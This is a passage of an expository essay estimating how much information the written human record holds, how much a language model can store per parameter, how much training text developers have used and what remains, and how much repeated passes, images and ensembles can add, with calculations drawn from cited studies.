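The shape of the scaling law cannot show whether the entropy rate h is zero. Dębowski shows that, under certain assumptions, power laws like Chinchilla's follow from the weaker version of Hilberg's formula. In a simple model of text, the part of the loss that more data can remove shrinks as D^−(1−β), where D is the amount of training data. Compression experiments give a β of about 0.8 and therefore an exponent of 0.2, compared with 0.28 to 0.37 in the two Chinchilla fits. The loss approaches h in this derivation, but the power law has the same form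 whether h is zero or not.

An entropy floor above zero would limit how well models can predict text, but it would not by itself keep them at the level of the people who wrote it. Much of the remaining entropy comes from choices that no skill could predict, such as a character's name or which of two synonyms a writer prefers. A model at the floor would be uncertain only about choices like these. It would have to correctly predict anything the earlier text determines, such as the numerical answer to a stated problem, even when most human readers could not.

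## How much information the whole written record holds, and how much a model can store

If English carries about 0.7 to 1 bit per character, multiplying that rate by the amount of text gives a rough figure for the information people have written down. At four characters per token, the 510 trillion tokens of the indexed web come to about 2 × 10¹⁵ characters, so

2.04 × 10¹⁵ characters × 0.7 to 1 bit per character ≈ 1.4 to 2.0 × 10¹⁵ bits

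or 180 to 255 terabytes. A dozen large hard drives could hold it.

Books hold much less text than the indexed web. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 1,075,899 volumes in Harvard Library's part of the Google Books project. The scanned text comes to about 276 billion tokens, or 0.05% of the indexed web. About 71,000 of the volumes have no usable text, and the others average 274,000 tokens. At that length, 100 million books would hold about a twentieth as much text as the indexed web.

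| Body of text | Tokens | Bits | Terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard's scanned books | 276 billion | 0.8–1.1 × 10¹² | 0.10–0.14 |
| 100 million books of the same length | 27 trillion | 0.8–1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 10–14 |
| Common Crawl | 130 trillion | 3.6–5.2 × 10¹⁴ | 46–65 |
| Indexed web | 510 trillion | 1.4–2.0 × 10¹⁵ | 180–255 |
| Whole web | 3,100 trillion | 0.9–1.2 × 10¹⁶ | 1,100–1,550 |

The last row includes pages that search engines don't index. Villalobos and colleagues estimated from the user statistics of large platforms that people uploaded 180 to 500 trillion tokens in 2024, and added up the yearly totals. All the rows apply a rate measured on English to text in many languages, so they are accurate only to within perhaps a factor of two, even if the token counts are right.

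### Why the true total is lower

Multiplying size by entropy counts every page as new, even if it resembles earlier text. An exact copy adds almost no information, because identifying the original among 250 billion pages takes about 38 bits, whereas encoding a new page of 7,000 characters takes at least 4,900. Common Crawl has collected more than 250 billion pages from only 75 billion distinct addresses. The table counts each address once, but different addresses can carry the same text, so it may still count some text more than once.

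Pages that share content without being copies are harder to allow for. When hundreds of sites rewrite one news story, a predictor given the first version needs fewer bits to encode the others. But the rate of 0.7 to 1 bit already includes some of this saving, because the lower estimates come from language models that learned many names and events in training. Strictly, the total should then include the model's size, since nobody could decode the text without the model, but a seven-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 gigabytes, which is negligible beside 180 terabytes.

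Long-range redundancy lowers the total further. Scheibner and colleagues found that the bits needed per character were still falling at 10,000 characters of context. The average web page is shorter than that, so most of the remaining reduction would have to come from connections between pages, which nobody can measure until a model can read a large part of the web at once. As a hypothetical example, if a third of all pages were copies and the rest needed only half a bit per character, the indexed web would hold 85 terabytes.

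### How much a model stores per parameter

A model stores what it learns in its parameters, and researchers have measured how many bits each parameter can hold. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) invented up to 20 million people, gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, and wrote short biographies from templates. Because the facts are random, their information content can be calculated exactly. A birth date with 67,200 possible values carries 16 bits, an employer from a list of 263 carries 8, and a whole person carries 47.6, not counting the name.

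They then trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters on the biographies and measured the loss on only the names and facts, ignoring the template wording. When each fact had appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. At 2 bits per parameter, the names and facts for ten million people would fill a model of about 240 million parameters. When each fact had appeared only 100 times, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter.

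When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, models that saw each useful fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as models trained without the junk. When a special marker was put in front of the useful text, they stored half as much. Web text is more like this mixture than like a clean set of biographies, so 2 bits per parameter is probably too high for facts learned from the web.

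Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on sequences of 64 tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704, and learning one sequence doesn't help the model predict another. If a trained model needs only 100 bits to encode a sequence, it must have memorised the other 604. As the researchers added sequences, the total memorised rose and then levelled off. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, the limit was about 25 million bits, the equivalent of 36,000 complete sequences.

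Morris and colleagues' models stored an average of 3.5 bits per parameter when each parameter took up 16 bits of memory, and only 3.8 when it took up 32, so most of the extra memory went unused. These figures are higher than Allen-Zhu and Li's, but Morris and colleagues counted every memorised bit, while Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts that a model had to pick out of English sentences.

Measurements from 2026 are mostly lower. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter for random sequences, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), which followed Morris and colleagues' method with random labels, reports about 0.8. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested small sets of parameters added to a finished model and found up to 2.0 bits per parameter, reported as a lower bound because training was short. Training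 is never guaranteed to make the best possible use of a network, so any of these models might have been able to store more. The studies that varied model size found that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

It is less certain whether that holds for very large models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) offers indirect evidence from testing 93 published models, with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, on facts that one cannot work out, such as the founding year of an obscure institution. The share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number active on each token. Allen-Zhu and Li had likewise found that such models lose little capacity compared with dense models of the same total size.

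### A ten-trillion-parameter model and the web

At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with ten trillion parameters could store

10¹³ × 2 to 3.6 bits = 2 to 3.6 × 10¹³ bits

or 2.5 to 4.5 terabytes. This is between 1% and 2.5% of the indexed web. Harvard's scanned books would take up at most 6% of the model, but 100 million books would need at least twice its capacity. To store the whole indexed web, a model would need 400 trillion to a quadrillion parameters.

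Even if developers kept only the best tenth of the web, that text would hold at least four times as much information as the model could store. Most rare facts would also appear far fewer than 100 times in training, so the model would store them at well below the full rate.

A model therefore cannot memorise the whole web, and this may be an advantage. When Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with real web text, models trained on small datasets memorised individual passages. Once a dataset held more information than the model could store, the model memorised individual passages less and predicted unseen text better. The researchers suggest that a model without room for every passage has to save space by storing what the passages have in common.

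### How much of the record is structure

Most of the bits in text record the writer's choice of words and details that appear nowhere else. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain 20.5 billion words but fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. At five characters per word, the same text carries 70 to 100 billion bits in total. If their estimate is right, at least four fifths of the information in even these books and articles is not factual knowledge.

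Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give a more general way to separate the two. They consider every program that can assign probabilities to a dataset X within a time limit T, and choose the program P that makes this total as small as possible:

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program, and the second is the average number of bits needed to encode the data using that program. Finzi and colleagues call the first term epiplexity. It measures the regularities that a learner with limited computation can find and use. The second term measures what still looks random to that learner.

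Nobody can search through all programs, so they estimate epiplexity from the way a model's loss falls during training. Early on, the model needs more bits per token than it will at the end. Adding up this excess over the whole run gives roughly the amount of information that has moved from the text into the model. For a very large model that follows the Chinchilla scaling law, the sum over D tokens is

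S = β/(1 − β) × B × D^(1−β)

in nats. With the original constants and the 510 trillion tokens of the indexed web, S is 5.4 × 10¹² nats, or 7.8 × 10¹² bits. That is about one terabyte, and 0.6% of the total information that the same scaling law implies. The refitted constants give half as much, 3.7 × 10¹² bits or 0.3%.

This calculation extends the scaling law far beyond the experiments it is based on, and Finzi and colleagues found that the method usually gives results several times higher than a more rigorous one. But even if the true share were ten times larger, more than 90% of the web's information would still look random to the model. On these figures, a ten-trillion-parameter model could store all the structure in the indexed web but only a small part of the text.

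Information that this measure counts as random can still be valuable. The measure counts a medical finding that appears on a single page as random, along with typing errors, because the finding doesn't help a model predict other pages. In the formula, doubling the amount of text, D, raises the structure, S, by 55% to 64%, depending on the constants, so each additional token adds less structure.

### Why more bits need not teach more

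Shannon's measure depends only on how probable a message is, and he never meant it to capture what a reader could do with the message. For example, Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes can be written as "multiply all the primes on any finite list, add one, and the result has a prime factor that is not on the list." At about one bit per character, those roughly 110 characters carry about 110 bits, while a random string of 110 letters and spaces carries 523. A student can reuse the proof's idea on other problems, but can't use the random string even to predict the next one.

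For a reader with unlimited time, the proof would carry even less information, because it follows from the axioms of arithmetic. Real learners have limited time, and Finzi and colleagues show how much difference this makes. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a short random key into a long string. By Shannon's measure, the string holds no more information than the key. But under standard assumptions in cryptography, a learner with limited time and no key cannot tell the string from noise, so for that learner the string has almost the maximum randomness and almost no epiplexity.

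They also trained language models to predict cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. They used three equally short rules. Rule 15 produces a periodic pattern, which the models soon predicted perfectly. The models made no progress on rule 30. Rule 54 produces moving shapes that collide, and the models kept improving on it with more computation and learned by far the most structure from it.

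Models can learn different amounts from the same data depending on how it is ordered. In another experiment, the team trained models on records of chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final board and the other with the board first. Both formats contain the same information by Shannon's measure, but working out the moves from the board is much harder than working out the board from the moves. The models that saw the board first had a higher loss but learned more structure. After a little further training, they solved chess puzzles about as well as the others and were clearly better at judging who was winning.

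### What a count of bits can limit

The number of bits a model can store limits how many facts it can recall. Storing the year an institution was founded takes about 9 bits if all one knows is that it falls within the past five centuries, and better training cannot reduce that. Li found that across 100 published models with known release dates, newer models did not recall detectably more obscure facts than older ones of the same size. To get more facts from a model, a developer must make it larger or let it look them up.

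Skills, unlike facts, don't seem to require a fixed number of parameters. Li cites work on the "densing law", which holds that the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance halves about every three and a half months. If factual recall had improved at that pace, scores on his questions would have risen by 1.3 percentage points a month for models of a given size. The measured rise was 0.13 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Some of the progress on ordinary tests may come from training on similar questions, but the contrast suggests that developers keep finding more compact ways to store skills.

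The amount of information in a learner's starting material also doesn't show how skilled the learner can become. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, yet AlphaZero used them to train a network with tens of millions of parameters that plays better than any person. The network's knowledge of openings and tactics came from computation that started with those rules.

Epiplexity is more relevant to developers than entropy, but Finzi and colleagues stress that it measures the amount of structure and not its subject, so a terabyte of structure could be mostly grammar and gossip. To calculate a limit on a model's ability in, say, mathematical research from a count of bits, we would need to know how much structure that skill requires and how much of it the written record contains, and none of these measurements gives either number.

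## How much of the human record is already used, and what is left

In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens. Their forecast growth rate would bring that to 58 trillion in 2026, or to 86 trillion if the starting point is Llama 3's training set. No developer has published a count as high as either figure, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish counts for their leading models.

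### Published token counts

Most of the published figures come from developers who release their models for download. The table uses the counts in *DeepSeek-V4*, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), *K2-Horizon* (2026), *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), *Kimi K2* (2025) and *Motif 3* (2026). The count for SmolLM3, a small model whose training data is public, comes from *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). Meta and Alibaba announced the top two figures.

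| Model | Developer | Year | Tokens processed (trillions) | Known about the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | 2025 | 40 | Text, images and video |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | 2025 | 36 | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 2026 | 33 | Corpus of more than 32 trillion |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Nvidia | 2026 | 25 | – |
| K2-Horizon 32B | MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi | 2026 | 22 | About 10 trillion synthetic |
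| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | 2026 | 20 | Includes synthetic web text |
| Solar Open | Upstage | 2026 | 19.7 | 4.5 trillion synthetic |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 2025 | 15.5 | – |
| Motif 3 | Motif | 2026 | 12.5 | About 70% from Nvidia's public datasets |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 2025 | 11.2 | – |

These are tokens processed, which can include repeats. DeepSeek's corpus held more than 32 trillion tokens, so V4-Pro's training covered it about once. Most of the other developers don't report unique and repeated text separately.

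People did not write all of the text in these corpora either. After subtracting synthetic text, the K2-Horizon corpus holds at most 12 trillion tokens of human text, and Solar Open's holds at most 15 trillion. DeepSeek does not say how much of its corpus is synthetic, though it does filter out batch-generated web pages. The corpora also overlap, so adding up their token counts would not show how much human text developers have used in total. Motif, for example, took nearly 9 trillion tokens from datasets that Nvidia had released.

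DeepSeek's corpus of 32 trillion tokens is equal in size to about 6% of the text in Google's index. If 10% to 40% of that text is worth keeping, as Villalobos and colleagues assume, the corpus equals 16% to 63% of what remains. Filtering Common Crawl the same way would leave only 13 to 52 trillion tokens, so a developer who relies on that archive may already be close to using all the text worth keeping. The shares actually used are lower, because DeepSeek's corpus also contains material from outside the web crawl.

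### Why the counts are below the forecast

Published token counts kept up with the forecast in 2025. The forecast, starting from Llama 3, was 36 trillion tokens, the same as the figure for Qwen3-Max. The largest count published for a 2026 model is slightly lower, at 33 trillion.

This doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, because DeepSeek's training run was also much smaller than the forecast assumed. At 20 tokens per parameter, 58 trillion tokens go with a budget of about 10²⁷ FLOP. For V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters, the usual formula gives

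6 × 49 × 10⁹ × 33 × 10¹² ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP

DeepSeek therefore used more than half the forecast amount of text with about a hundredth of the compute. A developer with 100 times as much compute and the same ratio of tokens to active parameters would need ten times as much text, or 330 trillion tokens. That is more than all the usable text in Google's index, so a company with that much compute has probably already had to repeat text, generate it or train a larger model.

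Developers of open models seem to have run short of compute before text. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Super, with 12 billion active parameters, on 25 trillion tokens, but trained the larger Ultra on only 20 trillion. The largest K2-Horizon model processed 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining, while four smaller ones processed about 22 trillion each. Moonshot AI nevertheless wrote in its Kimi K2 report that it was trying to get its model to learn more from each token because high-quality human data was becoming scarce.

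New human text also arrives slowly. For Ultra, Nvidia extended its collection of public code from GitHub, where programmers share their work, to September 2025. The update added 173 billion tokens, less than 1% of what the model processed.

Some developers no longer publish token counts for their training data. Alibaba says only that Qwen3.5, released in 2026, was trained on "trillions" of text and image tokens, although The Decoder reports that this was considerably more than for the previous model. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 without describing its training data. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the largest training runs of 2026 matched the forecast.

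### What is shrinking the supply

Websites can ask crawlers, the programs that collect pages, to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. The audit by Shayne Longpre and colleagues found that these requests covered only about 5% of all the text in C4, a widely used collection of web pages, but a much larger share of the text from the most heavily used sources. Websites' terms of use restricted 45% of the text in C4. The sites that turned crawlers away were therefore mostly the large, well-maintained ones that developers value most.

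A robots.txt file is only a request, and crawlers can ignore it. Since July 2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, has blocked AI crawlers by default on sites that newly sign up. Neither method removes pages that developers have already copied, so both mainly reduce access to new text.

People are also writing less on some public websites. *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, describes the decline of Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. New questions fell from more than 200,000 a month at their peak to under 50,000 two years after ChatGPT appeared. A study of 24,304 active contributors found that the most skilled were more likely to leave. The share of unanswered questions rose from 19.9% to 25.7%.

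The loss in tokens is tiny. If a question and its answers come to 1,000 tokens (an assumed figure), 150,000 fewer questions a month means 1.8 billion fewer tokens a year, less than a ten-thousandth of DeepSeek's corpus. The loss in coverage is greater, because fewer people publicly describe what goes wrong with new programming tools and how they fixed it.

Machine-written pages are another problem for new crawls. TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a Chinese article about AI companies buying old books, cites an estimate from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that AI has generated 51.7% of newly published web content since early 2025. Before ChatGPT, the share was close to zero. Such estimates depend on software that classifies text as human- or machine-written, sometimes incorrectly.

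Even if the estimate is right, it hardly changes the date when text runs out. Halving the growth of human text from 7% to 3.5% a year would bring the date forward by about two months, since most of the stock already exists. Developers can still use archived pages from before 2022. But collecting new facts from the web will take more filtering. DeepSeek already does some to avoid the damage that training on machine-made text can cause.

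### Books, licences and conversations

Printed books are another source of human text. TMTPost, citing the news site 404 Media, reports that AI companies buy used books through a data broker in orders of 1,000 to a million. Workers cut off the spines, feed the pages through fast scanners and send the paper for recycling. Anthropic began doing this in early 2024 and spent tens of millions of dollars on millions of books within a year.

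At 125,000 tokens per book, a trillion tokens takes eight million books. Judging by Anthropic's spending, books cost very roughly $10 each, so a trillion tokens would cost about $80 million. A large AI company can afford that, but the supply of books is limited. The broker's catalogue lists 111 million titles, which would come to about 14 trillion tokens at the same length, less than half of DeepSeek's corpus. Books are therefore much more useful for improving the quality of a training set than for adding to its size.

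In June 2025, US judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's scanning of books it had bought was fair use, an exception in copyright law, because training a model puts the text to a new purpose. He also ruled that the company had infringed copyright by downloading about seven million pirated books. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and another judge gave final approval in July 2026.

That ruling does not settle what developers may do with books they hold under a licence. In July 2026, the publishers Hachette, Cengage and Elsevier and the novelist Scott Turow sued Google, claiming that it trained Gemini on books that publishers had licensed only for limited uses such as Google Books. New licences are available, but authors and publishers may not accept the prices offered. An executive at Packt, a publisher of technical books, told reporters that AI companies offer about $10 per book for a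 permanent licence and called this economically unattractive.

Chatbot developers also receive text from their users. Meta listed people's conversations with its assistant among the training data for Llama 4. OpenAI's models reportedly generated 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or about 46 trillion tokens a year. Assuming users typed one word for every ten they received, they were already writing about 4.6 trillion tokens a year. Developers can also learn from these conversations which problems people bring to a model and when its answers fail. However, some of the text is private, and much of it is repeated requests or pasted passages.

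### Languages with less text

A worldwide total hides large differences between languages. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, cites a survey in which Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content, compared with nearly half for English. Applied to Google's index, that share gives

510 trillion × 0.013 ≈ 6.6 trillion tokens

of which 0.7 to 2.7 trillion would be worth keeping. This is a rough figure, because surveys disagree about the languages of the web and Google's index may cover Chinese sites poorly. But a developer who wanted 30 trillion tokens of Chinese text could not find them on the public web.

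Much Chinese writing is on closed platforms. The owners of the messaging service WeChat and the video app Douyin do not share their data with outside developers, and Chinese publishers have begun to forbid AI training on their work. In June 2026, China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build checked training datasets by 2028 for fields including manufacturing, energy, health care and finance. The plan is meant to address both gaps in specialised knowledge and the shortage of Chinese text.

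The shortage seems to limit models less than these figures suggest, because much of what a model learns from one language carries over to others. Before any further training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 93.1% and 90.8% on two broad exams in Chinese and 90.1% on MMLU, which is in English. The exams differ in difficulty, but the model shows no obvious weakness in Chinese. Local knowledge carries over less easily. The same model scored only 51.1% on MultiLoKo, a test of local facts in many languages.

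Upstage, a South Korean company, made up for the shortage of Korean text partly by generating more. Synthetic text reached 64% of the data in the later phases of training its Solar Open model. Generating text this way can put into Korean what a model learned in English, but it can't supply facts about Korea that nobody has written down.

### Closed platforms and private messages

Villalobos and colleagues also estimated how much text lies outside search engines. For Facebook, they assumed that each of three billion users writes one post of 60 tokens and five comments of 26 tokens a month:

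3 × 10⁹ users × 190 tokens × 12 months ≈ 7 trillion tokens a year

Facebook users are estimated to write 10 trillion tokens a year, or 100 trillion over ten years. Facebook receives 3.6% of web traffic, so if text is proportional to traffic, all social media platforms together hold about 3,000 trillion tokens. The same method gives 1,370 trillion from Twitter, 580 trillion from Instagram and 140 trillion from Reddit. The geometric mean of the four estimates is 760 trillion, which is described as accurate only to within a factor of ten.

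One estimate for messaging starts from the 100 billion messages a day that Meta's apps carried in 2020. It converts the average message length in one sample, 5.66 words, to 4.5 tokens, which gives 165 trillion tokens a year and over a quadrillion in total. This conversion is wrong. At 0.8 words per token, 5.66 words make about 7 tokens, so the yearly figure should be about 260 trillion.

Counting the text on platforms and in messaging apps makes little difference to the forecast. Platforms together hold about a quadrillion tokens, and messaging apps hold about another quadrillion. With a generous estimate for the indexed web, the total comes to about three quadrillion. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that this larger supply would delay the date when text runs out by about a year and a half. They doubted that developers could use most of the added text, because training on private messages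 would seriously violate people's privacy, several competing companies hold the text, and its quality is probably low.

### Turning images and video into tokens

To compare pictures with text, Villalobos and colleagues had to decide how many text tokens one image is worth. One study had estimated that an image carries at least as much information as about 3 tokens of text, while software that prepares images for models often uses hundreds. They took the geometric mean of these extremes. With 300 as the upper figure, that is

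√(3 × 300) = 30 tokens per image

If people take a trillion pictures a year and each picture counts as 30 tokens, ten years of pictures come to 300 trillion tokens, the reported figure. At 3 or 300 tokens per picture, the total would be 30 trillion or 3,000 trillion. The estimate counts all the pictures people take, though most never appear on the public web.

The video estimate starts with the 500 hours that people upload to YouTube every minute, which is almost a trillion seconds a year, or 9.5 trillion over ten years. YouTube accounts for about 7% of internet traffic, so dividing by 0.07 gives 135 trillion seconds for the whole internet. The paper's stated method counts each second as one image worth 30 tokens, which would make about 4,000 trillion tokens. But its published total is 1,350 trillion, which matches 10 tokens per second.

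Adding 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion of video to the 510 trillion on the indexed web would make the stock about four times as large, but at the forecast's growth rate it would last only about 20 months longer. A higher estimate for video would add almost another year. If only the speech in videos is useful, at perhaps 3 tokens per second, video would add about 400 trillion tokens, which is less than the indexed web contains.

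People could produce much more video than they do now. The roughly seven billion camera sensors made in 2020 would produce more than 1,000 times the video on the internet if they all recorded for a year. Astronomy and genomics already produce data equivalent to about 10¹⁸ tokens, a thousand times the stock of text. But these data are very repetitive and noisy, and nobody knows how much they would help a language model.

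### Whether images improve ability with text

Token equivalents are useful for the forecast only if images can replace some text in training. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of adding images. The models had 71 million to 3 billion active parameters and were trained on 250 billion tokens of text. Some were also trained on up to 75 billion tokens of images, either paired with captions or placed within documents.

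Models trained with and without images had about the same average scores on 16 text tests. The clearest improvement was in spatial reasoning, where models that had seen images did better on written questions about mazes and maps. This advantage grew with model size. This is good evidence that models can learn something from images that is useful for text tasks and hard to learn from text alone.

The team also fitted scaling laws to work out how much compute a model trained on text and images needs to predict text as well as a text-only model. Adding one image token for every ten text tokens raised the total compute by 4.7%, and adding three raised it by 16.9%.

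The same fit implies that adding images slightly reduced the amount of text needed. In the mixture with the most images, the compute spent on text fell by about 10%. Wu and colleagues found that the best amount of text grows as roughly the 0.35 power of that compute, so a 10% cut in compute means only about 4% less text (0.9^0.35 ≈ 0.96). On this estimate, a developer would have to add images equal to almost a third of the text to reduce the text by 4%. The models were small and were not trained on video, so larger ones might benefit more.

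Results from larger projects are consistent with this but harder to interpret. *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) says that training on text and images together improved the model's abilities with both. The model processed about 15 trillion tokens of mixed data, so images are already a normal part of training at that scale. Developers still use little video. In the main training stage described in *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), video, with or without sound, supplied about 0.4 trillion of some 4 trillion tokens, while audio supplied 2 trillion.

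### LeCun's argument from what a child sees

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2024 that AI can't reach human level by learning from text alone, because people learn most of what they know through their senses. He compared a language model with a four-year-old. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens of two bytes each takes in 2 × 10¹³ bytes. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun assumed that the optic nerves have two million fibres in total, each carrying 10 bytes per second:

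16,000 × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10⁶ fibres × 10 bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

The child takes in more than 50 times as much data as the model. In later talks, LeCun used about one byte per second for each fibre, which lowers the child's total to about 10¹⁴ bytes. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens, at four bytes each, come to slightly more than that, so by this estimate a large model already takes in about as much raw data as a four-year-old sees.

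Raw bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn, since visual input changes little from one moment to the next. At 30 tokens per second, the rate that Villalobos and colleagues describe for video, the child's 16,000 hours come to 1.7 billion tokens, or about 7 gigabytes of text. That is less than 1/100,000 of LeCun's first figure. LeCun accepts that vision is highly repetitive but considers this an advantage, because a learner can find structure only in data that is partly predictable.

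His argument is strongest for knowledge that people rarely write down, such as how a cloth folds or how hard to grip an egg. The improvement in spatial reasoning that Wu and colleagues found modestly supports this. For mathematics or law, where people have written down much more of what they know, the number of bytes reaching a child's eyes has little bearing on whether text is enough.

LeCun replies to the example of blind people that touch also carries a lot of data. A more direct test of his view would be to train models on large amounts of video and measure how much less text they then need. LeCun would expect ordinary language models to do less well in this test than the networks he favours, which predict an abstract summary of what will happen next instead of every word or pixel. The experiments by Wu and colleagues did not include any such networks.

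## What repeating text and training harder on it can add

A developer who has used all the text worth keeping can train on it again. The forecast that text will run out around 2028 already allows for this by counting the stock up to five times. That allowance is based largely on experiments in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023). Researchers have since tried to get more out of each pass, and have disagreed about whether a developer who is short of text should make more passes or build a larger model.

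### What another pass is worth

Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens. They compared models of the same size that processed the same number of tokens but had different amounts of unique text. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion. The gains faded with many more passes, and the loss began to rise partway through some runs of 44 passes.

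To describe the fading, they assumed that each repeat of a text is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. Adding up the repeats gives the effective amount of data:

D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. R\* is a constant that sets how quickly repeats lose value, and the fit put it at 15.4, so each repeat is worth about 6% less than the last. For a developer who trains four times on 100 trillion unique tokens, R is 3 and the result is

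100 + 100 × 15.4 × (1 − e^(−3/15.4)) ≈ 373 trillion tokens

The model processes 400 trillion tokens and learns about as much as it would from 373 trillion new ones. More passes give these figures:

| Passes | Tokens processed (trillions) | Effective tokens (trillions) | Value of the last pass, compared with new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 400 | 373 | 85% |
| 8 | 800 | 662 | 66% |
| 16 | 1,600 | 1,058 | 39% |
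| 40 | 4,000 | 1,517 | 8% |

However many passes the developer makes, the total never exceeds 1,640 trillion.

Code can extend the supply of training data further. When Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of the natural-language text with Python code, average scores on 19 language tasks did not fall. They suggested doubling a dataset by adding code and then training on it four times, which gives eight times as many training tokens as one pass through the original dataset.

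The formula can't account for repeats that make a model worse, only for repeats that add nothing. Muennighoff and colleagues knew that some of their models got worse with too many passes, and they left most of those runs out of the fit. They suspected that better regularisation would prevent the damage.

### Fixed text and unlimited compute

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied how low the loss could go if they had only 200 million tokens of web text but no limit on compute. With the usual settings, extra passes over the text and extra parameters both stopped helping. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, and the best loss with these settings was about 3.75 nats per token.

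The main change they made was to weight decay, which shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every training step and so makes memorising harder. Developers usually set it to 0.1. For the two largest models the best value was 3.2, about 30 times as high. With weight decay, learning rate and number of passes tuned for each size, larger models were always better, and the losses followed

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

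with N in billions of parameters. The 3.43 is the estimated loss of an infinitely large model trained this way.

Several smaller models together can do better than that. Kim and colleagues trained copies of a 300-million-parameter model on the same text, each with a different random start and data order, and averaged their predictions. Three copies were enough to beat 3.43. With settings chosen for large ensembles, the estimated limit was 3.27 for infinitely many copies, and 3.17 if the model was also infinitely large. One proposed explanation is that a single model tends to rely on one of several useful clues in the data, while independently trained copies rely on different ones.

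The team estimated how much data the usual method would need to match these losses. It would need 5.17 times as much to match the 3.17 limit, though that figure depends on several extrapolations. It would need 3.75 times as much to match the best ensemble the team actually trained, which combined five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, and 2.09 times as much to match a single well-regularised model of that size.

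Running an ensemble takes a lot of computation because every copy has to process every prompt. Kim and colleagues therefore trained one new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of the original text and text generated by an ensemble of eight. This technique, called distillation, kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. When the generated text came from a single model instead, a new model of the same size still outperformed it, as long as the mixture included the original text.

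They also tried part of the method on an already pretrained model, the three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. Eight copies, each trained further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests. A single copy trained on all 73 billion tokens with standard settings scored 39.2%. Strong weight decay did not help here. Much of the gain came from a smaller batch size (updating the model after fewer examples), so some of the reduction in data came from improving on poor standard settings.

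If the fivefold saving in data held for the largest models, training sets would catch up with the stock of text about two years later. The compute required is a bigger obstacle. A compute-optimal run on 200 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Training the ensemble of five models, with about 16 passes for each, takes about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 11,000 times as much. Applying the same multiple to a compute-optimal run on 100 trillion tokens gives about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, more than a hundred times what Nesov expects the largest run of 2031 to use. At 200 million tokens, a single regularised model needs about a tenth of the ensemble's compute, but its gain is equivalent to only doubling the data. So for the next several years, developers would have enough compute to get only a small part of the gain Kim and colleagues measured.

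### Larger models or more passes

Muennighoff and colleagues advised developers with limited compute to increase passes over the text faster than parameters, because in their fitted formula surplus parameters lost value about three times as quickly as repeated text. They tested this with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. The model sized by their formula had 27% fewer parameters than one sized by the Chinchilla law, and it reached a lower loss.

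In May 2026, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, reached the opposite conclusion. They trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 passes. Their formula counts every repeated token as if it were new and then adds a penalty for overfitting, in its simplest form

penalty = P × R × N/U

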